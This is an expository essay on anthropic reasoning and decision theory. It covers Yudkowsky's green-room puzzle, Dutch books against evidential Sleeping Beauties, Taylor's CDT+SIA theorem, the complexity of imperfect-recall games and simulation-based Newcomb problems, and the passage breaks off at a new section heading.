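The 90% credence works well in other uses, so updating may not be the problem. A commenter on the post imagined an outsider who opens one door and answers for the whole group. If the person inside is a decider, the outsider should say yes and expect $910. If not, yes is worth only 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190, and the outsider should say no. Each case comes up half the time, so this policy averages $805, which is better than always saying no. Similarly, if only one copy, picked in advance, has a say in Yudkowsky's puzzle, the policy of saying yes on seeing green has an expected value beforehand of 9/20 × $12 − 1/20 × $52 = +$2.80. The plan and the update agree when only one person's observation can control the result.

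*Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (2023), by the LessWrong contributor Ape in the coat, adds a private bet to Yudkowsky's puzzle. Everyone guesses how the coin landed, winning $10 if right and losing $10 if wrong. People who guess heads on green and tails on red are right 18 times out of 20, so they should use the 90% probability for this bet while still refusing the collective offer. Ape in the coat explains this with two probabilities. "I" might have seen red, so seeing green is evidence that raises my probability of heads to 90%. A "decider" is by definition someone who sees green, so a decider learns nothing from it and stays at 50%.

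Radford Neal objected that this abandons standard probability theory, because one person ends up with two probabilities for the same event. Ape in the coat replied that two different events are involved, "this person sees green" and "any person sees green". The probability of heads is 50% given only that somebody sees green, but 90% given everything that a person holding a green marble knows. The 50% is better understood as the weight to use when evaluating a rule that everyone follows.

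Neal, in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, keeps the update and rejects the assumption that the others will choose as you do. Suppose each of the others says yes to the collective offer with probability p if they see green. If you hold a green marble, there are 17 other green marbles after heads and one after tails, so saying yes adds

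0.9 × p^17 × $12 − 0.1 × p × $52

to the expected total. If the group agreed to refuse and people only occasionally slip, p is small, the first term almost vanishes, and saying yes makes things worse. You therefore have no reason to abandon the plan. Saying yes is better only if p is above about 0.955. The figure of +$5.60 is the result for p = 1, where everyone else has abandoned the plan already.

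One critic thought you should refuse even then, because if the winnings go to a charity, it loses an average of $20 a game when everyone says yes. The critic conceded after Neal pointed out that if the other 19 always say yes, the charity loses an average of $22.80 with a policy of refusing and $20 with a policy of accepting. Your refusal can block the deal only when your marble is green, which is nine times as likely when the deal is good as when it is bad.

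So there are two stable arrangements, one where everyone refuses and one where everyone accepts. Both remain stable despite occasional mistakes, but the second loses $20. As with action-optimality, an inferior policy can pass a test that checks only one choice at a time.

Ape in the coat complained that Neal had solved a more convenient problem, and asked what would happen if a single yes were enough to trigger the deal. In that case, people who can randomise independently can do better than refusing every time. If each says yes 1% of the time on seeing green, the deal goes through in about 17% of games when the coin lands heads and 2% when it lands tails. The best probability of saying yes is about 4.5%, which gains $1.09 on average. Neal's approach handles this version too, but it depends on the players being able to choose separately.

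Yudkowsky's copies may not be able to do that. If they run the same deterministic program in identical green rooms, a yes from one really does come with a yes from all the others. Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should claim only its share of the responsibility. After heads, a copy in a green room is one of 18 who jointly bring about the gain, and after tails, it is one of two who bring about the loss. A yes is then worth

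0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2.

In the charity problem, the same division makes "yes" worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and "no" worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. This ranking matches the plan because the division cancels the effect of the update. Learning that you are a decider makes tails nine times as probable as heads, because tails has nine times as many deciders, and the division makes each tails decider count for a ninth as much.

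Yudkowsky disliked the suggestion, and it is strained as an account of responsibility. Any one of the nine can reduce the donation to nothing by disagreeing, so each has full control in the ordinary sense. But the suggestion does show where the double counting occurs. The $910 figure comes from giving tails extra weight because there are nine deciders, and then counting the whole $1,000 for each of them. An agent that combines EDT with SIA makes the same mistake with Beauty's coupons.

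In *SUDT*, Fallenstein gives a different reason for keeping to the plan, using the version with a million people. Suppose the coin has landed so that Omega asks only one person, and it is not you. There is still a fact about what you would have answered. If all the participants reason the same way, your answer is linked to the answer of the person Omega does ask, so it matters in that universe too. In the charity problem, heads can come up in ten equally likely ways, one for each possible decider. Learning that you are a decider rules out nine of them as descriptions of where you are. But in all ten, the size of the donation depends on what people who reason like you say when they are deciders.

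Fallenstein calls this a "probably counterfactual mugging" because the observation makes the universes where refusing helps improbable, whereas in counterfactual mugging it rules them out. As with the million copies, Fallenstein objects only to using the updated belief in the expected utility calculation, not to the update itself or the link between the decisions. Neal's diagnosis fits independent people better and Fallenstein's fits copies better, but refusing is the right choice under both.

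### A sure loss for evidential Beauties

A bookmaker can exploit the same double counting. Hitchcock's argument against halfers uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails, and at each waking she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If she accepts them all, she loses 5 however the coin lands. A halfer who follows EDT avoids the guaranteed loss by declining the waking bets, as Schwarz's driver declined a similar one. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of halfing, relies on this type of reply and argues that CDT is unsuitable for Beauty's problem.

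The escape depends on her having the same information at every waking. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives her coloured rooms instead. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets the first waking. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second fair coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The bookmaker offers two bets:

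- Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin landed "grey".
- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

| Rooms, Monday then Tuesday (each with probability 1/4) | First bet | Second bet, all wakings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, black | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
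| Black, white | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The first bet has an average gain of 1, so it is worth taking. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three of the four sequences include exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders should both give each of these a credence of 1/3, which gives "opposite" a credence of 2/3. A follower of CDT values the return at 2/3 × 33 = 22, less than the price of 24, and declines. A follower of EDT treats accepting here as strong evidence that she also accepts in black rooms. She expects to gain 18 from two bets with probability 2/3 and to lose 24 with probability 1/3, an average gain of 4, so she accepts. She reasons the same way in a black room, and across all the bets she loses 2 for certain.

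Seeing the white room rules out the black-grey sequence, the only one where accepting in a black room loses money, so she counts only the black-room bets that win. UDT1.1 averages over all four sequences. Accepting in both colours is worth −3, accepting in only one −1.5, and refusing 0, so a UDT agent takes the first bet and refuses the second. The original version of UDT also refuses if it assumes that the two colours get the same answer, because it never rules out the black-grey sequence.

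Conitzer notes that a follower of EDT could avoid the loss by refusing to let her choice in one room affect her beliefs about rooms that look different, but finds this unreasonable. If a brain scan showed that colour has no influence on her decisions, her choice in a white room would be evidence about her choice in a black one. Even if the link is imperfect, accepting in the white room is worthwhile for her as long as it raises her credence that she accepts in the black room by more than a third.

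She could also change her credences. If her reference class contains only the wakings in white and black rooms, she gives "opposite" a credence of 1/2 when she wakes in a white room, and the second bet looks bad even under EDT. Conitzer objects that leaving out the grey waking is hard to justify except by pointing to the bets. A third option is to restrict EDT to cases where a choice is evidence about something in the environment, such as a predictor's action, and not about the agent's other choices. Conitzer doubts whether anyone can do this coherently.

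The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks, so he has no unfair advantage in knowledge. He could sleep, wake and forget alongside her, and she would still lose even if he explained the whole scheme in advance. The result does not depend on amnesia either. Conitzer replaces the white and black wakings with two psychological twins who share a bank account, and they make the same losing bets. He accepts that a sure loss for a group is weaker evidence of irrationality than one for a single person. But unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, the twins want exactly the same thing, so a conflict of interests cannot explain their loss.

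### The cost of a complete policy

UDT1.1 avoids these losses by comparing whole policies, but the number of policies grows extremely fast. *UDT1.01* (2024) considers an agent that makes an observation and then acts at each of n steps. With |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations, there are roughly |A|^(|O|^n) policies to check. Even with two actions, two observations and ten steps, there can be about a thousand histories to plan for and more than 10^307 policies.

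A cleverer search can't fix this in general, because an environment could reward one particular policy and punish every other. *UDT1.01* therefore proposes restricting the environments considered and returning to choosing one action at a time. The agent starts with a guess about what it does in every situation. It then checks whether doing slightly more of some action in its present situation would raise expected utility across all the universes it considers, and adjusts its guess accordingly. This should lead it to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

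Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the agent's own probability of fighting, p. The expected reward is 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p², which is highest at p = 1/4. An agent will find this value without comparing every policy if it raises p when it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time and lowers p when it expects to fight more.

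The method can also get stuck on a poor policy. In Dai's game with the numbered copies, an agent that starts with the same probability of choosing A for both numbers will adjust the two together until each is 1/2. It then wins only half the time, and changing the probability for just one number doesn't help. If the two probabilities start even slightly different, the adjustments widen the difference until the copies always choose differently. In Yudkowsky's green rooms, if the copies can randomise independently, an agent that starts nearly certain to say yes will settle on the policy that loses $20.

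## Checking the policy against beliefs about where one is

An agent using UDT1.1 picks its policy before it looks at its input, so it never has to work out which instance it is. In most theories of choice, the agent first forms a belief about its situation and then picks an act. If such an agent already has the ex ante optimal policy in mind, do its beliefs about where it is give it a reason to deviate from that policy when it acts?

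The absent-minded driver had no reason to change his plan if he combined CDT with SIA credences, or EDT with halfer credences. Under other combinations, he wanted to change it. These two combinations also work in a much wider range of problems. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this for CDT in the paper that introduced the driver. Later authors extended the proof, found a counterpart for EDT, and worked out where the two combinations fall short.

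### Which beliefs go with which decision theory

In 2010, Rachael Briggs used bets on Sleeping Beauty's coin to argue that a causal decision theorist should be a thirder and an evidential decision theorist should be a halfer. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) uses a simple game to show what causal halfers and evidential thirders lose. Beauty presses Left or Right every time she wakes. If the coin lands heads, she wakes once, and Left pays x. If it lands tails, she wakes twice, and Right pays 2 each time. The other presses pay nothing, and she wants the largest total. The table gives the expected payoff she calculates for each button.

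| How Beauty decides | Left | Right | She presses Left if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, judged on Sunday | x/2 | 2 | x > 4 |
| CDT, thirder | x/3 | 4/3 | x > 4 |
| EDT, halfer | x/2 | 2 | x > 4 |
| CDT, halfer | x/2 | 1 | x > 2 |
| EDT, thirder | x/3 | 8/3 | x > 8 |

If x is 3, a causal halfer presses Left and averages 1.5, although Right would have averaged 2. If x is 5, an evidential thirder presses Right and averages 2, although Left would have averaged 2.5.

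A bookmaker can turn either mistake into a certain profit. Hitchcock's bets do this to a causal halfer, and Briggs's do it to an evidential thirder. Armstrong's coupons can also be used for this. An evidential thirder who adds up her gains will pay 75p at each waking for a coupon that pays £1 on tails. On Sunday she will also accept a fair bet that wins her 62.5p on heads and loses her 62.5p on tails. Between the coupons and the bet, she loses 12.5p however the coin lands.

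### Every optimal policy passes the causal test

Beauty's presses in this game do not interact, whereas the driver's choice at one exit determines whether he reaches the next. Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves a result that covers both kinds of problem, as well as agents that make several different observations.

Taylor's environments consist of states. In each state the agent receives an observation and takes an act, and the state and act together determine the probabilities of the next state. A run starts in a given state and stops at a terminal state, which has a utility. The agent is memoryless, meaning its policy can depend only on its current observation. It cannot tell apart two states that produce the same observation, whether they belong to different universes or the same one.

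"Cartesian" means that a sharp line separates the agent from its environment, and the agent affects the environment only by acting in these states. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging fit the format if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, because the copy's choice is then another state where the agent acts. Taylor also assumes that the expected number of steps in a run is finite.

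Three quantities describe a policy π:

- V(s) is the expected utility from state s onwards if the agent follows π.
- Q(s, a) is the expected utility if the agent takes act a in state s, this once, and follows π afterwards.
- F(s) is the expected number of visits to s during a run.

Let F(o) be the sum of F(s) over all the states that produce observation o. An agent that observes o has credence F(s)/F(o) that it is in state s. This extends SIA to decision trees. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues call it generalised thirding in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the expected number of visits to each of the three possible wakings is 1/2, so each gets a credence of 1/3.

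The causal expected utility of an act a on observation o is then

EU(a) = Σ F(s)/F(o) × Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states that produce o. The policy passes the test if every act that it sometimes takes on o has the highest causal expected utility of all the acts available there. An agent that expects to follow the policy everywhere else then has no reason to depart from it now. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable.

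Taylor's proof shows that a policy that fails the test cannot be optimal.

1. Suppose the policy fails. On some observation o, it sometimes takes act b, although act a has a higher causal expected utility.
2. Change the policy slightly, so that on o it takes a more often, by a small probability ε, and b less often by the same amount.
3. At a single visit to a state s that produces o, this change is worth ε × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)], provided that the agent follows the old policy afterwards.
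4. Add up these gains over all the visits in a run. The expected total is ε × Σ F(s) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]. This ignores runs where the change alters two or more acts, but their probability is of the order of ε², so their effect becomes negligible as ε shrinks.
5. The total equals ε × F(o) × [EU(a) − EU(b)], which is positive by step 1. For a small enough ε, the changed policy therefore has a higher expected utility than the original.

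The fourth step shows how an agent that considers one act at a time can evaluate a policy that governs many. A very small change of policy hardly ever alters more than one act in the same run. Its effect is therefore the sum of the effects of altering each act alone, which CDT calculates. The agent must use the credences of generalised thirding because a state that occurs twice as often gives the change twice as many chances to have an effect.

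The driver's case makes this concrete. If he continues with probability 2/3, his credences in the first and second exits are 3/5 and 2/5. At the first exit, continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 and leaving is worth 0. At the second exit, continuing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 4. Continuing instead of leaving therefore changes his expected payoff by

3/5 × 2 − 2/5 × 3 = 0,

and he has no reason to abandon the plan. If he had set out with a fair coin instead, his credences would be 2/3 and 1/3, and continuing would gain him 2/3 × 2.5 − 1/3 × 3 = 2/3. Multiplying this by the 1.5 exits that he visits on an average journey gives 1, which is the slope of his planned payoff, 4 − 6p, at p = 1/2. The positive sign tells him to continue more often.

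The calculation correctly shows whether the driver should continue more or less often, but not by how much. For example, a driver who expects to leave at every exit thinks that continuing will bring him 4, but a policy of always continuing would bring him only 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turned the theorem into an exact condition in a 2022 working paper, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates it. When decisions are linked only through exact copies, a policy passes the causal test if and only if the ex ante payoff has no upward slope in the direction of any act.

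The agent must be able to randomise, because the proof works by shifting a small amount of probability from one act to another. This is why no plan passed the check when the driver had no coin.

### Policies that pass without being optimal

A policy that no small change would improve need not be the best policy. Suppose two instances with the same observation each choose A or B. They earn 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If the agent expects to choose A every time, an instance that chooses B on its own will reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. Always choosing A therefore passes the test, although always choosing B would earn twice as much.

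If q is the probability of choosing B, the payoff is (1 − q)² + 2q², and its slope is 6q − 2. Both q = 0 and q = 1 pass the check, because any small change from either lowers the payoff. So does q = 1/3, where the slope is zero. An instance whose partner chooses B a third of the time expects 2/3 from either act and has no reason to change, even though 2/3 is the lowest payoff of any policy. This problem does not arise for the driver, because his payoff curve has a single peak and the slope condition holds nowhere else.

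Wei Dai thought such cases made the combination of CDT and SIA look "obviously crazy". Dai changed the driver's payoffs to 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for passing both. The driver should plainly continue every time. But if he expects to leave every time, he is certain he is at the first exit, and he expects that if he continues now he will leave at the second and get 0. He therefore prefers to leave now, so the policy of leaving every time also passes the check.

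The test can also miss an improvement that needs several changes at once. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a driver who gets 6 for continuing twice and then leaving, and nothing otherwise. If he always leaves, continuing just once still earns him nothing, so he has no reason to do it. But tossing a fair coin at every exit would earn him 0.75 on average.

A policy can include plainly bad instructions for situations that it never produces. Suppose the agent makes the two choices between A and B in sequence and remembers the first. A policy that begins with B and would follow A with B earns 2, because it never begins with A. Following A with B would earn 0, while following A with A would earn 1, but the expected number of visits to that state is zero. Taylor leaves the credences unnormalised, so the state has a weight of zero and every act in it passes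 the check.

If the agent begins with A by mistake one time in a hundred, it loses 1 whenever the bad instruction matters, but its expected loss beforehand is only 0.01. Tewolde and Zhang favour the second measure for AI systems and teams because they think such agents should care how an act affects the whole plan. Someone who thinks an agent should do the best it can from its present position will prefer the first measure.

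If a policy passes this check, game theorists call it an equilibrium, because each instance does the best it can given what the others do. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and proved that such equilibria always exist. For a single agent, existence follows from Taylor's theorem, because an optimal policy always exists and always passes the check.

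### The same test for evidential halfers

An evidential decision theorist would not get stuck on A when both instances have the same observation. It treats its choice as evidence of what the other instance does, so it compares 1 for A with 2 for B. In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld proved a version of the theorem for evidential decision theorists who use the credences of a double halfer.

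These credences follow generalised double halving. A history is a complete run from start to finish. On observing o, the agent eliminates every history in which o never occurs and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. If P(z) is the probability of a remaining history z under the agent's policy, and P(o) is the probability that o occurs at least once, the agent's credence in z is P(z)/P(o). If k instances observe o in that history, the agent splits this credence equally among them, giving each P(z)/(P(o) × k).

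Now suppose that the agent considers responding to o with an act, or a mixture of acts, α. It assumes that every instance that observes o will respond with α, and that instances with other observations will follow the existing policy. Its expected utility is a sum over all the positions where it might be:

EU(α) = Σ (over histories z that contain o) Σ (over the k positions in z) P(z | α)/(P(o) × k) × u(z).

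Within each history, the same term appears k times and contains a factor of 1/k, so the division cancels. This leaves

EU(α) = 1/P(o) × Σ P(z | α) × u(z),

where the sum runs over the histories that contain o. The agent's response to o cannot affect whether o ever occurs, because it only begins to act on the response once o has occurred. P(o) is therefore the same for every α. The histories that do not contain o are also unaffected, so adding them back changes every option's total by the same amount. The agent ends up ranking its responses by their ex ante expected utility.

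An optimal policy must pass this test, since no change to its response to any observation can improve it. If the agent only ever makes one observation, no other policy passes. This is why Schwarz's halfer driver found the right p without having to start from it.

Dai called the step of splitting credence among the instances and adding it back up "a null operation", and asked whether it had any significance. Oesterheld replied that its only purpose was to produce a version of EDT with self-locating beliefs, and added: "From a purely mathematical point of view, I think it's nonsense." The algebra supports Dai, since even an uneven division would give the same result, as the shares within a history would still add up to the credence in that history. An agent who agrees with Adlam that nothing determines the shares could also pass the test.

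Dai also doubted that histories without o should be eliminated. At best, eliminating them makes no difference, and at worst it stops instances with different observations from coordinating. In the game with A and B, suppose that one instance sees a red light and the other a green one. If the agent expects to choose A on red, it does best to choose A on green, and vice versa. Always choosing A now passes the evidential test too. Tewolde and colleagues use a game of this form to show that an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, since always choosing A would still be an equilibrium if the payoff of 2 were raised to a million.

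The solutions are therefore nested. Every optimal policy passes the evidential test with double halving, and every policy that passes the evidential test passes the causal test with thirding. Neither statement is true in reverse. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski (2019) at first equated the two combinations with the original version of UDT, but accepted a correction from Dai, who ranked all three by their power to coordinate. CDT with SIA cannot coordinate even instances that observe the same thing. EDT with SSA can coordinate those, but not instances with different observations. The original UDT can probably coordinate some instances with different observations, and the rest need UDT1.1.

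An evidential agent can do worse by treating its choice as evidence about instances with different observations. Conitzer shows this with a three-sided coin, in a simpler relative of the coloured-room Dutch book. Beauty wakes once in a red room if the coin lands heads and once in a green room if it lands tails. In either case only Left pays, and it pays 3. If the coin lands on its edge, she wakes once in each room, and only Right pays, 2 each time. Beforehand, always pressing Left is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2, and always pressing Right is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. But in a red room, a halfer has a credence of 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in edge. If she assumes that she would press the same button in a green room, she expects 1.5 from Left and 2 from Right, so she presses Right. The same reasoning applies in a green room, so she ends up following the policy that was worth less beforehand.

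Oesterheld's theorem avoids this by assuming that the agent holds its policy for other observations fixed. This assumption restricts what the agent may infer from its own choice, and the theorem gives no independent reason for it. Oesterheld concluded that an agent needs the ex ante perspective to have consistent preferences over whole policies, because EDT can favour one policy after one observation and a different policy after another.

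### How hard it is to find these policies

Taylor found UDT "philosophically satisfying" but hoped that a test at the moment of action would lead to a more direct algorithm. The best policy is not necessarily hard to find just because the number of policies grows extremely fast, which was the previous section's objection to UDT1.1. For agents that remember everything they have seen and done, an algorithm can find the best one without checking every policy, in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree.

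When the agent can forget, however, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, like the driver's 4p − 3p². Its degree can be as high as the largest number of decisions in a run. Tewolde and colleagues show that one can build a decision problem with imperfect recall from any polynomial, so finding the best policy is as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial over the same range. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected payoff is NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, a class that includes many famously difficult puzzles. The problem is NP-hard even for trees only three moves deep where the agent makes a single kind of observation.

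Policies that pass the tests are easier to find. The next table gives the results for a single agent, drawn from the two papers by Tewolde and colleagues and from earlier work. "Moderate precision" allows an error that shrinks polynomially as the problem grows, and "high precision" requires one that shrinks exponentially.

| Task | Moderate precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some policy reaches a given payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
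| Find a policy that passes with EDT and double halving | Polynomial time, if the number of acts per observation is fixed | PLS-complete, under the same condition |
| Find a policy that passes with CDT and thirding | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

PLS contains problems solvable by repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring solution, though this may take a very large number of moves. CLS is a subclass for problems whose solutions vary continuously, and most researchers believe it is strictly easier. If the number of acts per observation is unlimited, no polynomial-time method can find the evidential equilibria, even at moderate precision, unless NP equals ZPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in expected polynomial time.

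The tests differ in difficulty because they consider different kinds of change. The causal test requires comparing only a finite list of acts at each observation, because the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts. The evidential test requires comparing all possible mixtures, and the payoff can rise and fall many times as the mixture varies. Without absentmindedness, when no observation can occur twice in the same run, the two tests coincide and are therefore equally difficult.

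Tewolde and colleagues ask whether CDT is therefore more suitable for agents with limited computing power. An agent can find a causal equilibrium by starting with any policy and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the expected payoff, much as *UDT1.01* proposes. This saves computation, but the agent may find a poor policy, with no guarantee that its instances coordinate well. Searching for a better equilibrium brings back the original difficulty, because deciding whether any causal equilibrium reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, as it is for evidential equilibria.

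### Whether good choices reveal the right belief

The argument that Beauty should be a thirder because thirding leads to good policies assumes that she follows causal decision theory. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) describes a simple version in which thirding seems correct because Hitchcock's bets exploit halfers and no bets exploit thirders. But if Beauty follows evidential decision theory, Briggs's bets exploit her for being a thirder.

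James Shaw argued for halfing instead, using a decision problem called the Waking Game. Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and she may not randomise. After heads, she gets $400 for pressing Left and $200 for pressing Right. After tails, she gets $200 if she presses Right every day, or if she presses Left on Monday and Right on at least one later day. Otherwise she gets $100. A causal thirder calculates that Right is worth $20 more than Left, whether she expects to press Left or Right at her other wakings. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $200. A causal halfer presses Left every time and averages $250.

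Conitzer replies with a game that has no coin toss. Beauty wakes on three days and gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she assumes that she presses the same button on the other two days, pressing Right today gains her $100, whichever button that is. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when she could have had $200. Halfers and thirders agree on her credences in this game, 1/3 for each day, so the loss must come from her instances' failure to coordinate rather than from her credences.

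The thirder's trouble in Shaw's game comes partly from the ban on randomising. If Beauty could randomise, her best policy would be to press Left about 91% of the time, for an average of about $252. By Taylor's theorem, a causal thirder who expected to follow this policy would have no reason to depart from it. But if she expected always to press Right, she would have no reason to depart from that either, so she would still need a way to choose the better policy.

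Conitzer also shows that Beauty can earn more with a mistaken credence than with a correct one, so higher earnings don't show that a credence is correct. In this example, a biased coin gives her the three-day game with probability 99%. Otherwise, she gets $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times in either case, so everyone should agree that her credence in the three-day game is 99%. She therefore presses Right every time and averages $99. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left every time and average $201.

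To remove the coordination problem, Conitzer turns to additive games, where each waking contributes separately to the total payoff and no act affects what happens later or what Beauty will know. Her expected total is then a linear function of the probabilities with which she chooses each act, so she cannot get stuck on a policy that is only locally best. A causal thirder always maximises her expected total in these games, but a causal halfer sometimes does not. Conitzer thinks this result gives some support to thirding but does not settle the question. A halfer can switch to EDT, or deny that Beauty, once awake, should still maximise the expected total as calculated on Sunday.

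There is another reason to separate the credence from the policy. Taylor's theorem holds for any utility function over complete histories, so being a thirder does not commit Beauty to a thirder's prices. Suppose that she cares about the average gain of her wakings and considers Armstrong's coupon at £x. Buying it at one tails waking adds only (1 − x)/2 to the average. A causal thirder values the purchase at

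2/3 × (1 − x)/2 − 1/3 × x = (1 − 2x)/3,

and pays up to £1/2. An evidential halfer with the same values pays the same amount. If they care about the total instead, both pay up to £2/3. The price responds to what Beauty values, and each credence gives the right price when she combines it with the decision theory that suits it.

The theorems therefore count against causal halfing and evidential thirding, at least for anyone who accepts the ex ante payoff as the standard. Someone with separate reasons to follow CDT can use them to argue for thirding, and someone with separate reasons to follow EDT can use them to argue for halfing. The theorems give no reason to prefer one of these combinations to the other, because the optimal policy is rational under both.

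Conitzer suggests looking for cases where beliefs and acts must agree, such as one in which Beauty receives chocolate as soon as she acts and cares only about the next few minutes. She would not care what she does at other wakings, so she could ignore what her choice indicates about them. But Conitzer doubts that such a restricted case can show much that the original puzzle does not. Judging how well she bets would still require choosing whether to count by wakings or by tosses.

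## Deciding what counts as an instance of the agent

Taylor's theorem and related results assume that the agent's decision is linked to others only through exact copies. But a predictor may have studied the agent without copying it, and a twin may merely think similarly. Before an agent can compare policies across the ensemble, it has to determine which events in each universe depend on its policy.

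### From exact copies to similar minds

There are five main candidates, which run from narrow to wide:

1. Exact copies that receive the same input. These occur wherever a world-program calls S with input X.
2. Programs that are logically equivalent to S. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considers a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S. If S returns Y, so does S′. The match can also be partial, since S′ may return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on some inputs but not others.
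3. Simulations that a predictor runs to find out what the agent will do.
4. Predictions that someone makes without a simulation, for example from the agent's background.
5. Other agents who reason in a similar way.

Even exact copies can be hard to count. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, asks whether two computers that run the same artificial mind in identical surroundings produce two conscious beings or one. Anyone who answers "two" must then decide whether a single computer that performs every operation in duplicate, to correct hardware errors, also produces two. The number matters under SIA and for a UDT agent that adds up the welfare of its instances, but not for a UDT agent that only wants money from a predictor, because every copy returns the same output.

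Dai's criterion covers all five candidates because it includes anything that depends logically on what S returns. But the post relies on the mathematical intuition subroutine to work out which things depend on it. In the program for counterfactual mugging, the prediction comes from a function whose code Dai leaves out. S has to examine this function and estimate how closely its output follows S's own.

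### Being the simulation in Newcomb's problem

A CDT agent normally takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because it cannot affect what is already in the closed one. This reasoning fails if the predictor simulates the agent. Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a reliable predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the agent. The agent making the choice might then be the copy, whose decision causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

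Cooper and colleagues calculate what follows if you have a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. If you are, taking only the closed box puts $1,000,000 in it. If you are not, it costs you the $1,000 in the open box. One-boxing is therefore better by

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends it.

Neal gets the same figure but points out that it depends on what the simulated person wants, since that person will never spend the money. An agent that would not care about the real person if it were simulated should decide as though it were real, and a CDT agent then takes both boxes. Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent, because the simulated person has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and can never be sure it isn't the real one. An agent with the physical kind of selfishness that Armstrong describes might still be indifferent.

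With a less accurate predictor, the problem has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor that is right 75% of the time by having it toss a fair coin. After heads, it fills the closed box at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent therefore has one instance after heads and two after tails. A halfer gives tails a credence of 1/2 and splits it equally between the two instances, so their credence that they are the simulation is 1/4. A thirder gives each of the three possible instances a credence of 1/3.

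CDT recommends taking one box under either rule if the open box holds $1,000. If it holds $400,000, one-boxing is still the better policy, worth $750,000 on average against $250,000 + $400,000 = $650,000 for taking both. A causal thirder still takes one box, because 1/3 × $1,000,000 is more than 2/3 × $400,000. But a causal halfer takes both, because 1/4 × $1,000,000 is less than 3/4 × $400,000.

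The credence also depends on why the predictor makes mistakes. Neal mentions that a predictor might simulate people accurately but have a careless assistant fill the boxes. If the assistant fills them incorrectly a quarter of the time, the accuracy is again 75%, but there are now two instances in every case, and both rules give a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation.

| Source of the errors | Rule | Credence in being simulated | CDT takes one box if the open box holds less than |
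|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor simulates only after tails | Halving | 1/4 | $333,333 |
| The predictor simulates only after tails | Thirding | 1/3 | $500,000 |
| A careless assistant | Either | 1/2 | $500,000 |

Judged beforehand, one-boxing is the better policy whenever the open box holds less than $500,000. The thirder chooses correctly in both cases, while the halfer's choice depends on how the errors arise.

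Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. The agent's credence in being real is then 1/4. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree, so if every instance takes one box with probability p, one-boxing is better by

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This expression is zero when p is about 0.99983, which is also the best policy to choose beforehand and earns eight cents more than always taking one box. But the expression is negative at p = 0. An agent that expects all its other instances to take both boxes gains nothing by taking only one, so a causal agent can also settle on a policy that earns just $1,000.

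### Prediction without a simulation

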